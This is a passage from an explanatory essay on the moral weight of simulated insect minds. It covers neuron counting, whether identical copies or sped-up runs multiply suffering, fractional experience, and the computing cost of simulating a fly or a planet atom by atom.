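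Tomasik is more open to minds within minds. He considers a nation of a billion people who work together like a single brain by passing messages to one another. He sees no reason to accept the principle, which some philosophers would use to deny that the nation is conscious, that a conscious being can't have conscious parts. Because the billion people already count separately, he is inclined to think that the national mind would matter about as much as one human mind that did the same things. He is more cautious about minds within ordinary brains. A rat's brain may contain a thousand parts as complex as an insect's brain, but when the rat hurts its foot, most of those parts go on passing signals as before, whereas an injured insect's whole brain responds.

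The case for several minds in one brain is stronger for the two hemispheres than for small clusters. Blackmon (2016), in *Hemispherectomies and Independently Conscious Brain Regions*, starts from patients who remain conscious after surgeons remove or disconnect one hemisphere. The remaining hemisphere was in much the same physical state shortly before the operation, so if having a mind depends only on a thing's internal physical state, that hemisphere was already conscious then. Blackmon concludes that typical human brains host many minds at once. One can avoid this conclusion by holding that a hemisphere's connections to the rest of the brain affect whether it has a mind of its own.

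The philosopher Luke Roelofs also considers the hemispheres an especially promising case, but objects to the assumption that conscious parts can't overlap. If they can, the number of subjects may be indefinite or enormous. Suppose a brain has 100 units and any 97 of them would be enough for a mind. There are 161,700 such sets of 97. If a brain of 200 units can also spare any 3%, there are about 82 billion sets, so doubling the size multiplies the count by about half a million. Hardly anyone believes that moral weight grows exponentially with brain size, and the obvious response is that minds sharing almost all their neurons shouldn't count separately. That response requires saying how much overlap is too much, which is close to Bostrom's question of whether experience can come in fractions.

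Rethink Priorities also looked at animals that could plausibly contain a few subjects rather than thousands. Its report gives a probability of up to 0.1 that a split-brain patient contains more than one subject, and at most 0.025 that an octopus contains nine, one for the central brain and one for each arm. Even if an octopus does contain nine subjects, this would change its weight by less than the choice between the square root and linear rules changes a fly's.

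### What counts as size in a program

A living fly's neurons are physical cells that an anatomist can count, but a neuron on Ye's chip is only a record in memory, and a programmer can change the number of records without changing what the simulated fly does.

For example, the programmer could duplicate every neuron in a point-neuron model and halve the strength of every connection. Each neuron would receive half as strong a signal from each of twice as many senders, so the network would behave exactly as before. The network's weight would double under the linear rule, rise by 41% under the square-root rule and stay the same under equal weight. Conversely, if two model neurons always receive identical inputs and follow the same equation, one neuron with outgoing connections twice as strong can replace both.

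It is also unclear whether silent neurons should count. When researchers activated the fly model's sugar sensors, only about 0.3% of its 140,000 neurons fired. If the silent neurons had been deleted, the remaining 400 or so would have fired at exactly the same moments. Someone who thinks that only actual events matter should therefore say that the full brain and the reduced one had the same experience, if they had any. Someone who thinks it also matters what the fly could have done will disagree, because the reduced brain would not have responded to a bitter taste.

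The crude honeybee from the first section is a set of rules for foraging and fleeing, and has no neurons. If weight is neuron count raised to any power above zero, it gets no weight, however closely it behaves like a real bee. One could assign it a real bee's neuron count, but then its weight would depend on which animal its programmer meant to imitate, and a simulation of an invented animal would have no real count to use.

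Counting operations instead of neurons doesn't help much, because the number of operations depends heavily on how a programmer writes the update, as the estimates for a mouse showed. Tomasik finds it wrong to give a brain more weight in proportion to the steps it wastes. He would also give roughly equal weight to a mind running on a huge Lego computer and the same mind running on a microscopic one, since both carry out the same algorithm. A natural refinement is to measure the smallest program that would do the same job, but there is no general method for finding it.

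A list of abilities, like the one Fischer's team used, at least gives the same result before and after a programmer merges or duplicates neurons. But it is hard to decide when a program has an ability. A few lines of code could make a simulated fly move less after repeated shocks, as depressed flies do, and someone would have to judge whether that should count the same as the behaviour of a living fly.

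## If a simulation is copied or sped up, does the suffering grow in proportion?

Suppose a programmer has a fly model that can suffer and runs it a million times with identical inputs. In every run, the fly lands on the same hot lamp and the same neurons fire at the same moments. If each run adds its own suffering, the number of subjects, N, is a million. If identical runs share a single experience, N is 1, and the other 999,999 runs add no suffering.

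### One experience or two

Bostrom named the two answers in his 2006 paper. Duplication is the view that two brains in identical states have two experiences, which are separate even though they feel exactly alike. Unification is the view that they have only one experience. He set aside whether there would be two persons, since one might think that a single person could have the same experience twice.

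The moral objection to copying a brain in severe pain counts in favour of Duplication. Bostrom also considers a torturer who learns that a brain in exactly the same state as his victim's already exists on a distant planet. If Unification is true, the torturer adds no pain to the universe as long as the two brains match. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that the distant brain could excuse him.

Bostrom then supposes that the universe is infinite, which he thought quite likely on the evidence of the time. Random processes have some chance, however small, of assembling a brain in any given state, so with infinitely many planets every possible brain state would almost certainly exist somewhere. If Unification is true, every possible experience would then exist exactly once, so nobody could cause or prevent any pain. Bostrom thinks we should reject Unification rather than accept this.

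Nobody knows whether the universe is infinite, but the argument doesn't require us to know. A finite universe might contain no exact match for any brain on Earth. If Unification is true, then whether burning a fly adds any pain depends on the size of the universe, which seems irrelevant.

Duplication also has trouble with an infinite universe. If infinitely many flies are already in pain, one more leaves the total at infinity. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, points out that decision theories break down in such a universe if they add up all of an action's consequences. Duplication still has a more modest advantage. It implies that the burnt fly's pain is an extra pain on Earth, which Unification denies, and we can count pains on Earth even if the total elsewhere is infinite.

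A supporter of Unification could look at proportions instead. The forum post *For The People Who Are Still Alive* suggests that if everyone exists somewhere, people should worry more about giving babies good futures than about ensuring that they are born. For the flies, the supporter would care about the share of a fly's copies that go on to land on the lamp. But that share depends on how many copies land there, so the supporter would have to count copies again, which Unification was supposed to avoid.

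Bostrom also argues that Unification would undermine evidence from measurements. Astronomers measure the temperature of the faint radiation left over from the early universe as about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe, some astronomers with faulty instruments read 3.1 instead. People can still trust the usual reading because, if the true value is 2.7, far more observers see 2.7 than 3.1. Unification would remove this reason for trust, since each distinct experience of reading the instrument would exist only once, however many astronomers had it.

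He also appeals to intuition, writing that if Unification were true, your brain might start to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that no other brain had ever been in, and stop at 10:34. A defender can reply that this misreads the view, because both brains could support one shared experience without either going blank, just as two printed copies of a novel contain the same novel. But pain seems more like a fire than a story, and two identical burning houses are two fires. *Functionalism and the Number of Minds* relies on a similar intuition: if someone copied a mind, its history and its surroundings to a place too far away to affect the original, the number of conscious minds would exactly double.

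Bostrom found only one explicit opinion in the literature, that of the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who favoured Unification. Zuboff imagined surgeons swapping two identical brains piece by piece across an operating table. If you are one of the brains, you don't move at any step, yet you end up on the other side. Zuboff argued that you must have been on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that there were two experiences throughout, however we describe the movement.

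### Doubts about counting copies

Some people who discuss identical copies online think of two synchronised copies as one individual in two places. The following gamble seems to support this view but isn't good evidence about copies. Suppose a hundred computers run exactly the same peaceful world, and their owner is running out of money. She can keep one computer for certain, or take a 1% chance of keeping all of them and a 99% chance of losing them all. If every copy has equal value, the options are equally good on average, but most people would presumably keep one. This seems to count against Duplication, but they would probably make the same choice if the hundred worlds were all different, because they don't want to risk losing everything.

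Counting identical copies only once raises a problem with copies that are nearly identical. If two simulated flies count as one until a single neuron in one of them fires a tenth of a millisecond late, that delay doubles the suffering. Giving flies less weight the more similar they are could avoid this jump, but it would also discount the suffering of living flies on a hot lamp and people with toothache, since they are similar too. In *Re: Bostrom Paper*, a message to a mailing list, Marchal (2008) accepted Bostrom's defence of Duplication for anyone who shares Bostrom's physicalist background, but found him unclear about when two brains or two experiences count as identical.

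### Splitting a computer down the middle

If copying a mind creates a second experience, when does that experience appear? Bostrom imagines a conscious program on a computer made of copper wires. An engineer first draws an imaginary line along the middle of every wire, then slides a thin insulator along it, splitting each wire into two thinner ones that carry the same signals. She does the same to the memory and the logic gates. Finally, she moves the two halves far apart, so that the one computer has become two.

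Bostrom concludes that the second mind appears when the insulator is inserted, because drawing an imaginary line changes nothing and the last step only moves apart two things that are already separate. No current crossed the line even before the insulator went in, but if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, current would have flowed around the blockage through the lower half. With the insulator in place, each half would respond independently if given a different input.

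In Reducing Suffering's *Is brain size morally relevant*, Tomasik describes another way to read the example. Sliding in an insulator seems too small a change to double the total amount of experience. If the total stays the same, each half has half as much experience as the original, so a computer with thick wires has more experience than one with thin wires running the same program. Almond, whom Tomasik cites, accepts that thicker wires give a mind more value. Tomasik doubts that wire thickness matters much and leans towards Bostrom's view.

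Anyone who objects that the mind on the computer wouldn't notice the insulator is already assuming a view about how many minds there are afterwards, as Tomasik explains elsewhere on Reducing Suffering. In a 2016 addition, he considers giving equal weight to every clear instance of a mind, which is close to Duplication, but says we would still have to decide what counts as an instance.

### Fractions of an experience

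Bostrom next asks what happens if the engineer stops partway. She might give each logic gate a twin and merge the two outputs before the next gate. This doesn't create a second mind, because one gate does far too little to produce an experience. If she lets larger parts of the program run separately for longer before merging the results, the extra circuits will eventually do enough to produce one. Bostrom's test is whether the extra circuits would have produced an experience if they had existed alone. By this test, a simulated fly might have two experiences of heat and only one of the smell of fruit.

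Suppose three backup computers simulate the same fly, take a majority vote after every step and all continue from the winning result. Under the rule, they merge too often to produce three experiences. If they voted only once a day, there would be three experiences for most of the day.

The engineer could also insert the insulator everywhere at once but make it leaky, so that each signal can cross with probability P. There is one computer if P is 1 and two if P is 0. If P is high, the two halves could still stay separate throughout a run and behave like two computers, but only by a huge coincidence. Bostrom suggests that a machine may need to be reliable to count as running a program. Reliability comes in degrees, so the number of experiences might be fractional, such as 1.78.

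The same puzzle arises for a single computer with unreliable parts. If chance could have disabled some parts but didn't, the computer ran the program normally. If some parts failed but gave the right outputs by luck, it only mimicked the program. In the hardest case, every part is inherently unreliable. Each logic gate might give the correct output 99% of the time, and on one lucky run every gate works correctly. Every part of the program is then in the same position, so one can't say that only a fragment of the experience occurs. It is also hard to believe that the whole experience vanishes when reliability drops below some exact level. Bostrom concludes that the amount of experience falls smoothly with reliability, so a machine might contain 0.85 of a mind.

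He gives no formula. The simplest one that fits his two end points is q = 2r − 1, where q is the quantity of experience on a lucky run and r is the probability that a gate gives the correct output. At r = 0.5 the outputs are random and q is 0.

| Reliability of each gate (r) | Quantity of experience (q) | A million lucky runs count as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 980,000 |
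| 0.925 | 0.85 | 850,000 |
| 0.65 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Lucky runs would almost never happen. With gates that are 99% reliable, a program of only 1,000 gate operations runs without error about once in 23,000 attempts. A point-neuron fly needs about 20 billion operations per simulated second, and at that reliability the chance of getting them all right is about 1 in 10^87,000,000. Real chips make errors so rarely that q would be almost exactly 1, so fractional experience hardly affects the total for the million flies.

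Chalmers argues that a woman whose toothache faded as chips replaced her neurons would be badly wrong about her own pain. Bostrom answers that the quantity of pain could fall from 1 to 0.3 without any change in how it feels. She would still be right that the toothache is agonising, but there would be less of it, just as there is less pain when one person has a toothache than when two do. Someone who finds this hard to accept could say instead that it is indeterminate whether the experience occurs. Bostrom thinks fractions could make that idea more precise.

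### Counting flies on shared hardware

A million simulated flies would usually share hardware. They all have the same wiring, and moving data from memory is the slowest part of the work, so a sensible programmer would store the wiring once. The processor would fetch the strength of one connection, apply it in thousands of flies and move on to the next connection. Each fly would have its own list of voltages, but the processor would always work on many flies at once.

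Chatbots run in a similar way, with one cluster of graphics processors (GPUs) interweaving the computations behind many users' replies. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, supposes that each of these computations would produce consciousness if it ran alone, and asks what follows when a cluster interweaves them. He draws on debates about personal identity to present two positions. On one, a cluster can hold many interwoven minds, and on the other, at most one. He considers both coherent and doesn't see how to resolve the disagreement.

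Duplication doesn't resolve it either, because it doesn't specify what counts as two brains on a chip. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Shiller discusses a definition that requires the components behind a system's important steps to belong mainly to that system. A website that supplies random numbers to many programs would fail, since its hardware serves all of them. A batch of flies would seem to fail too. But Bostrom's test suggests that the flies are separate, because a fly given a different input would respond on its own while the others carried on as before.

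Bostrom's test can count a million flies even when the computer is simulating only one. If the software detected that all million runs were identical, it could compute a single fly and give each user a link to it, creating a separate copy only when a user changed the input to her fly. The test would still count a million flies before anyone made a change, because each user's fly would behave differently if it were given a different input.

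The forum post *Moral patienthood of simulated minds allows uncountabe infinity of value* takes this to an extreme by describing software that offers a separate virtual machine for every real number, so that a finite computer appears to contain infinitely many minds. An obvious reply is that offering a machine isn't the same as running one. Colin Klein's account of computation, which Bostrom also discusses, supports this reply. The account is based on a computer's physical parts and what each is disposed to do, and the linked flies share all their parts.

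| How the computer runs a million identical flies | What it repeats for each fly | Number of experiences if Duplication is true |
|---|---|---|
| On a million separate chips | everything | 1 million |
| In turns on one processor | voltages and arithmetic | probably 1 million |
| In batches on one processor | voltages and arithmetic, but not fetching the wiring | disputed |
| Once, with a million links | nothing | 1, if hardware is what counts |

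On Unification, there is one experience in every row.

### How long copies stay identical

Small differences quickly make the copies diverge. In the sugar test, the fly model's sugar-sensing neurons together fire about 3,000 times a second, at random moments. If two runs use different random numbers, there is a 45% chance that their inputs differ in the first 0.1 milliseconds. After one millisecond, the chance that they have received the same input is about 1 in 400.

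Runs can diverge even with the same random numbers, because computers round off their results and a graphics processor may add up a neuron's inputs in a different order each time, which can change the last digit. In Ye's fly, compressing the stored states was enough to change most of the individual firings. To get a million identical flies, researchers would therefore have to fix the random numbers, the inputs and the order of the arithmetic. They sometimes do this to check a result, but they don't need a million repeats for that. Someone who starts a million runs usually wants to see different outcomes, so strictly identical copies are likely to be rare.

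Different neural firings might still produce the same experience, so a supporter of Unification could say that flies share an experience whenever they feel exactly the same. That would apply to living insects too. Suppose an insect's experience at any moment combines 40 features, each either present or absent. This allows about a trillion combinations, but there are around 10^19 insects, so at any moment they could have at most about a trillion experiences between them, or one for every ten million insects. Few people who care about insects would accept this, which is another reason to prefer Duplication.

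### Running a fly faster

Suppose the programmer runs a single fly at 1,000 times normal speed, in a virtual room that speeds up with it. In one hour of the programmer's time, the fly lives through 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If it spends a tenth of that time in pain, the pain can be counted as either 100 hours in the fly's time or six minutes in the programmer's.

Counting 100 hours seems natural, since nothing inside the room reveals how fast the computer is. Shulman and Bostrom rely on this intuition to argue that digital minds could have a superhuman capacity for welfare. Electronic circuits can carry signals millions of times faster than neurons, so an emulated human brain might experience many lifetimes in a few hours. The formula for total suffering also counts 100 hours, because t is time as the subject feels it.

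Mogensen questions the intuition. He imagines that tiny probes record all the activity in a woman's nervous system throughout her life. After her death, programmers use the recordings to simulate her life several times, once in under an hour and once over decades. Each simulated woman has the same experiences in the same order, so each life seems to contain the same amount of pain.

Mogensen replies that we have to decide which moments to compare before we can call the two lives indistinguishable. Matching moments by the calendar inside the simulation assumes that inner time is what counts. If we match them by a clock outside, the fast and slow women feel quite different things at most moments. It also isn't enough that some way of matching them exists. Suppose two minds have almost no memory, and one feels a constant pain for one second while the other feels the same pain for two. We can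 pair every moment of the longer pain with a moment of the shorter one that feels just the same, yet the longer pain is surely worse.

A computationalist can argue instead that both simulations run the same computation, and that an abstract computation is a series of steps with no particular duration. Mogensen considers this lack of duration a known limitation of abstract models, since experience takes place in time. But the fly model's equations do include a kind of time. They fix how fast a voltage fades relative to everything else in the fly, though not relative to an outside clock. It isn't obvious why speed relative to an outside clock should affect how bad the pain is.

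Mogensen also asks what it could mean for time to feel longer. One theory is that a person's thoughts speed up compared with events around them. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. Mogensen sees no reason why faster thoughts alone should make a pain worse.

On another theory, experience consists of separate frames, like a film, and time feels longer when there are more frames per second. Insects might have more frames per second than humans. A flickering light looks steady to humans above about 60 flashes a second, but honeybees and flies can detect flicker up to somewhere between 200 and 350. If felt time followed the same ratio, one second of an insect's pain would count as three to six seconds of a human's.

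Mogensen doubts that dividing a pain into more frames makes it worse, unless the extra frames fill unconscious gaps between the existing ones. If each frame lasts x milliseconds and each gap y milliseconds, filling the gaps multiplies the pain by at most 1 + y/x, which is 2 if frames and gaps are equally long. Pain could become a million times worse in this way only if people were conscious for just a millionth of their waking lives. He finds clock time a more plausible measure than it first appears, but leaves open the possibility that neither felt time nor clock time matters in itself.

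Measuring suffering by clock time gives odd results for simulations. Loihi 2 chips ran the sugar test about 80 times faster than ordinary software did. If the test were painful, the ordinary software would cause about 80 times as much suffering by this measure, even though the model is the same, and switching to a faster computer would reduce the simulated fly's suffering.

Suppose a processor can simulate 1,000 hours of fly life per hour. With the same amount of computing, it could run 1,000 different flies in turns, each at normal speed, or one fly at 1,000 times normal speed.

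| In one hour by the clock | 1,000 flies at normal speed | One fly at 1,000 times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of fly life | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clock hours, added up over all flies | 1,000 | 1 |
| Clock hours the processor spends computing flies | 1 | 1 |

If suffering depends on how much fly life the computer simulates, the two options contain the same amount of suffering, provided the flies spend the same share of their lives in pain. Measuring suffering by clock time gives different totals only if a fly keeps suffering while the processor is running the others. Unification would also give different totals if the 1,000 flies were identical, because they would all share one hour of experience, while the fast fly would live through 1,000 different hours.

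The same reasoning applies to one fly simulated at different speeds. Simulating 1,000 hours of its life takes the same number of steps whether the computer finishes in an hour or in six weeks. The faster run contains no more suffering unless the programmer uses the saved time to simulate more flies. But it gives her less time to step in. At 1,000 times normal speed, a fly that lands on a hot lamp has been there for more than 16 simulated hours after one real minute.

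## What would it take to simulate a world atom by atom?

One processor can run dozens of point-neuron fly simulations at once, and a fast machine can run them faster than real time. Neither is possible when a program computes the position and motion of every atom. Such a program has to simulate the water in the fly's gut and the hairs on its legs as well as its brain. No existing computer comes close to simulating an insect this way, and by a rough estimate even one with the mass of a planet could simulate only about 10,000 flies. Whether the extra detail would add any suffering is a separate question from how much computing it requires.

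### How molecular dynamics works

Chemists and materials scientists simulate atoms with molecular dynamics, a method that treats each atom as a small ball obeying Newton's laws. The program starts with a position and velocity for every atom, plus a force field, a set of formulas for how atoms push and pull one another. In a typical force field, a chemical bond acts like a spring, opposite charges attract, and any two atoms repel strongly if they get too close. The numbers in the formulas come from quantum chemistry, as *Engineering Supercomputing Platforms for Biomolecular Applications* (2025) explains.

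At each step the program adds up the forces on an atom and divides by its mass to get its acceleration, a. It then moves the atom forward by a short time Δt:

x(new) = x + vΔt + ½aΔt²

v(new) = v + ½(a + a(new))Δt

Here x is the atom's position, v is its velocity, and a(new) is the acceleration that the program calculates from the new positions. Then the cycle repeats. Most of the computing goes into calculating the forces, because every atom has hundreds of neighbours within a nanometre and electric charges act over even longer distances.

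An atom-by-atom simulation has to advance in very short time steps. A hydrogen atom bound to oxygen vibrates about once every 10 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). If each step were that long, the atom would overshoot, the forces would grow, and the simulated molecule would fly apart. Programs therefore usually take steps of about one femtosecond, which means 10^15 steps for every simulated second.

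### The largest runs so far

In *Multiscale light-matter dynamics in quantum materials* (2025), researchers reported a simulation of 1.23 trillion atoms, which they ran on the American supercomputer Aurora. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling*, went slightly further. They simulated 1.34 trillion atoms of iron germanium, a magnetic crystal, on 12.45 million processor cores of the Chinese machine LineShine. (With a much simpler force formula, a group reached about 20 trillion atoms in 2019.)

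The block of iron germanium was about three micrometres long, small enough to fit inside a red blood cell. The speed that Chen and colleagues report implies that each step took about 24 seconds. If each step simulated one femtosecond, a full day of computing would cover less than four trillionths of a second.

*Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026) describes a far larger simulation, of reactor steel in 708,600 blocks of two trillion atoms each. The total is 1.4 × 10^18 atoms, more than 1% of the number in a fruit fly. But the simulation is meant to cover years of wear, and a year contains 3 × 10^22 femtoseconds, so the method can't be following every vibration. It probably helps that steel is a regular crystal in which most atoms hardly move, whereas a fly is mostly liquid.

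More hardware lets a simulation include more atoms but doesn't make it run much faster, because each step depends on the one before. *LAMMPS-KOKKOS* (2025) tested a widely used program on the largest supercomputers. With enough processors, the program reached about 1,000 steps per second for simple forces, whatever the number of atoms, and never more than 100 for forces that let chemical bonds form and break. At 1,000 steps per second, simulating one second takes about 32,000 years. Specially built machines can be hundreds of times faster, but only for small systems.

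### A very simple cell

The most complete simulations of a living thing are of a bacterium called JCVI-syn3A. Biologists at the J. Craig Venter Institute removed genes from it until it had fewer than 500, about as few as it needs to grow and divide. The cell is 400 nanometres across, and it and some surrounding water together contain more than six billion atoms.

Stevens, Grünewald and colleagues (2023), in *Molecular dynamics simulation of an entire cell*, built a model of the whole bacterium from beads that each stand for about four heavy atoms. This grouping speeds up a simulation roughly a thousandfold, but the model still needed 561 million beads, most of them water. They couldn't run it because the standard software had trouble with so many particles. A later model, in *Compartment‐guided assembly of large‐scale molecular models with Bentopy*, has half the real cell's diameter to make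 the computing easier. The largest comparable simulation to include every atom, reported in *Biomolecular interactions modulate macromolecular structure and dynamics* (2016), covered 103 million atoms from the inside of a bacterium for 20 nanoseconds.

Computers are getting closer to being able to simulate a full-size cell. In *SO3LR Tauri* (2026), a single graphics processor calculated the forces on two billion atoms, a third of a minimal cell. Doing this once took 52 minutes, and simulating the cell from one division to the next would take more than 10^18 steps, each requiring a new force calculation.

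Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated the cell's whole life cycle without modelling individual atoms. Their model follows molecules as they move, react and copy the cell's DNA, using different methods for different processes. According to the University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, one 105-minute cycle took six days on two graphics processors, and the simulated cells divided on average within two minutes of the real cell's time. At 1,000 steps per second, simulating the same 105 minutes atom by atom would take about 200 million years.

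### One fly, atom by atom

A fruit fly weighs about one milligram, mostly water, and a milligram of water contains 10^20 atoms. That is as many as in 17 billion minimal cells. Assuming steps of one femtosecond and 1,000 operations per atom at each step, running the fly in real time takes

10^20 atoms × 10^15 steps per second × 1,000 operations = 10^38 operations per second

The point-neuron fly needs about 2 × 10^10, so the atomic fly costs 5 × 10^27 times as much.

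The figure of 1,000 operations is probably too low. Even with simple forces, an atom in water has some 400 others within a nanometre, and each pair takes several operations. Chen and colleagues' run used roughly 800,000 operations per atom per step, judging by its reported speed, partly because it also tracked each atom's magnetism. Simulating a fly would also require computationally demanding forces, because digesting sugar breaks chemical bonds and ordinary force fields don't allow that. Steps of two or four femtoseconds would offset a little of this increase. A reasonable range might be 10^38 to 10^41.

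Leaving out the water would remove most of the atoms from the simulation, but *Scientific applications of quantum computing* (2026) warns that biological simulations can become unrealistic without the surrounding water, salts and membranes.

Nobody could supply the atoms' starting positions, either. Stevens and colleagues had measured counts of each protein in their cell, but they placed most of the proteins at random. An atomic fly would need similar guesses about the position of every molecule in every synapse, so it could be the most detailed fly model and still have low fidelity. Even with perfect starting positions, it would soon diverge from the real fly, because tiny rounding errors grow quickly when molecules collide.

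### A planet-sized computer

Bostrom estimated that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second. If simulating one fly atom by atom takes 10^38 operations per second, that computer could simulate 10,000 flies. The Earth has about 10^19 living insects, a million billion times as many. Turning a living planet into such a computer to simulate insects atom by atom would therefore leave far fewer insects, and far less suffering if each one suffered as much as before.

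Even the 10,000 flies could not run in real time, because signals would take too long to cross the hardware. If the computer weighs as much as the Earth, it has about 10^50 atoms, so it performs one operation per second for every 100 million atoms. Simulating one atom in real time takes 10^18 operations per second, which requires 10^26 atoms of hardware, a block about ten centimetres wide. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross that block, and the simulation would have to complete some 300,000 steps in that time. Running the flies more slowly reduces the hardware needed per simulated atom and so shortens the distances, but by this arithmetic they would still have to run at least 10,000 times slower than real flies. The computer would therefore produce its 10,000 hours of fly life per hour by running a hundred million or more very slow flies.

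If speed doesn't matter, the computer can hold many more flies. Storing a position and a velocity for each atom of a fly takes about 2 × 10^22 bits. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza, 2025) cites Anders Sandberg's estimate that a realistic computer the size of Jupiter could store 10^47 bits, which is room for trillions of trillions of flies. Such a computer could therefore hold as many flies as there are insects on Earth, but each fly would need 32 million years to live through one second. In any given century, the simulated flies would experience a million billion times less life than Earth's insects do. The amount of suffering would be comparable only if we measured how long it lasts by time outside the simulation.

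Better computers could overturn the comparison. The physicist Seth Lloyd showed in 2000 that quantum mechanics limits how fast anything can compute. With total energy E, a computer can perform at most

2E / (πħ) operations per second

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10^−34 joule-seconds. Counting all the energy in its mass, one kilogram could reach 5 × 10^50 operations per second. That is enough for five trillion atomic flies, whereas a kilogram of living flies is only about a million. A computer at the limit would be a ball of radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees, which doesn't sound like something anyone could build. But it wouldn't have to reach the limit. It would match living flies, kilogram for kilogram, at a five-millionth of Lloyd's speed.

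Heat is a more immediate obstacle. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature releases at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules of heat. If each operation erased one bit, simulating one fly atom by atom in real time would give off 3 × 10^17 watts, nearly twice the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The Sun's entire output could power about a billion such simulations. In principle, a computer can avoid this heat by never erasing anything. *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019) mentions the idea that such reversible computing might allow endless simulations on a finite supply of energy. Vazza objects that some erasing is unavoidable, since correcting an error means discarding the wrong value.

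The claim that atomic simulation means fewer animals applies to computers in the range Bostrom had in mind. It could be false for a civilisation with nearly reversible computers 10^15 times faster, though it's hard to say how likely such machines are.

### Electrons make it worse

Molecular dynamics is itself a simplification. Electrons hold real atoms together and follow quantum mechanics, but the force field only approximates their effects.

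To describe quantum particles exactly, a computer needs a number for every combination of states they could be in together, not just a list of each particle's state. With two possible states per particle, ten particles have 2^10, or 1,024, combinations, and each added particle doubles the total. For 300 particles, the program would have to store about 10^90 numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (around 10^80), and a fly has more than 10^20 electrons.

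In practice, physicists approximate. Density functional theory replaces the full list with the density of electrons at each point in space, which is much shorter. In *Extreme-Scale Linear-Scaling Kohn-Sham DFT at 100 Million Atoms*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a method of this kind to a hundred million atoms, about a trillionth of the number in a fly. Researchers, including Chen and colleagues, also use such calculations to train faster programs that predict the forces on atoms.

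In 1982 Richard Feynman proposed using one quantum system to imitate another. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in combinations of 0 and 1, so 300 qubits can represent all the combinations of 300 two-state particles at once. Lloyd showed in 1996 how to run such a simulation. The computer divides time into short slices and, in each slice, applies the interactions between neighbouring particles one after another. The work then grows roughly in proportion to the number of particles, instead of doubling with each one added.

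A quantum computer would make an exact quantum simulation of a fly possible, but the simulation would take a vast amount of computing. It would need at least one qubit, and probably many more, for each of the fly's electrons, and electrons move so fast that the time slices would have to be far shorter than a femtosecond. The simulation would therefore take more than the 10^38 operations of the ordinary atomic one. The extra computing would be worthwhile only if a fly's brain depends on quantum effects that force fields miss, and few neuroscientists think it does.

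### Vazza's Earth

Vazza, an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, wanted to know whether our world could be a simulation. He calculated the most information that physics allows in a region of space, which depends on the region's surface area. He then multiplied that amount by the energy needed to write one bit at the temperature of empty space.

| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail (metres) | Information (bits) | Energy to store it once (joules) |
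|---|---|---|---|
| The visible universe | 1.6 × 10^−35 | 3.5 × 10^124 | 8.9 × 10^101 |
| The Earth | 1.6 × 10^−35 | 9.8 × 10^74 | 2.6 × 10^52 |
| The Earth at "low resolution" | 1.2 × 10^−23 | 1.65 × 10^51 | 4.3 × 10^28 |

The simulation in the first row would need 10^30 times more energy than the visible universe contains. The second would require converting all the stars of a globular cluster, several hundred thousand Suns, into energy. The third would need only the energy the Sun gives off in two minutes. Vazza made the third simulation detailed enough to include the most energetic neutrinos that detectors have recorded passing through the Earth. That detail requires extremely short time steps, and he calculated that even a black hole working as a computer would take at least 14 million years to simulate one second.

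Vazza's "low resolution" is still about ten trillion times finer than an atom, so these figures greatly overstate the computing needed to simulate Earth atom by atom. By the same arithmetic as for the fly, 10^50 atoms at 10^18 operations per second each would take 10^68 operations per second. Bostrom's planet-sized computer would need about three billion billion years for each simulated second. Even at this level of detail, it is hard to fault Vazza's conclusion that nobody in a universe like ours is running such a simulation, unless they have something close to Lloyd's ultimate computer.

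Bostrom replies that nobody needs to simulate a world atom by atom. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he writes that a simulation has to include only enough to seem real to those inside it, and that critiques like Vazza's miss the point. He adds that the computer might be in a universe with different physics. Vazza had considered this, and found that some combinations of physical constants would make his low-resolution simulation of Earth feasible, though they differ from ours by orders of magnitude. Edge and Brown (2026) published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal. In Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they argue that the thing to simulate is experience, and that a video game doesn't compute the molecules in its walls. They also report Vazza's answer that once several people share a world and do experiments in it, the computing needed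 soon rises towards what it would take to simulate the planet. They say he asserts this without arguing for it. Vazza (2026) responded on social media that he stands by his paper, and that he had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test.

Vazza and Bostrom agree more than the tone suggests. Vazza has shown that simulating a complete physical Earth is infeasible, and Bostrom never assumed a simulation that complete. But Bostrom's defence raises a problem when applied to animals, because every way of making a simulated world feasible involves leaving things out, and insects are an obvious candidate.

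### Computing only what someone sees

Computer games draw only what the player can see, and some create the landscape as the player reaches it. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that takes this to an extreme. A tree would be a rough shape until someone walked up to it, and would have cells only while someone looked at it through a microscope.

The difficulty is keeping the world consistent when the program skips details that nobody is observing. Suppose a simulated biologist paints a white dot on a bee in the morning. The program can stop computing the bee when it flies off, but if she sees it again in the afternoon, it must still have the dot. A short record is enough for that. If she dissects the bee's brain to look for traces of what it learned that day, the program has to produce plausible ones. It could simulate the hours it skipped, or it could generate synapses that look about right.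 With the second method, the bee could have a memory of being chased by a hornet even though the program never simulated the chase in any detail.

Scientists use milder versions of these tricks. In *BioEmu2*, Gastegger, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the shapes a protein takes and how they change over time, orders of magnitude faster than molecular dynamics. The model is faster because it jumps ahead without computing every femtosecond in between. A similar model for insects might predict where a moth will be in ten minutes without computing its flight or anything it might have felt along the way.

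### Replacing animals with statistics

A cheaper shortcut is to stop representing single animals. Ecologists often describe a field of aphids and ladybirds with two equations:

dA/dt = rA − kAL

dL/dt = cAL − mL

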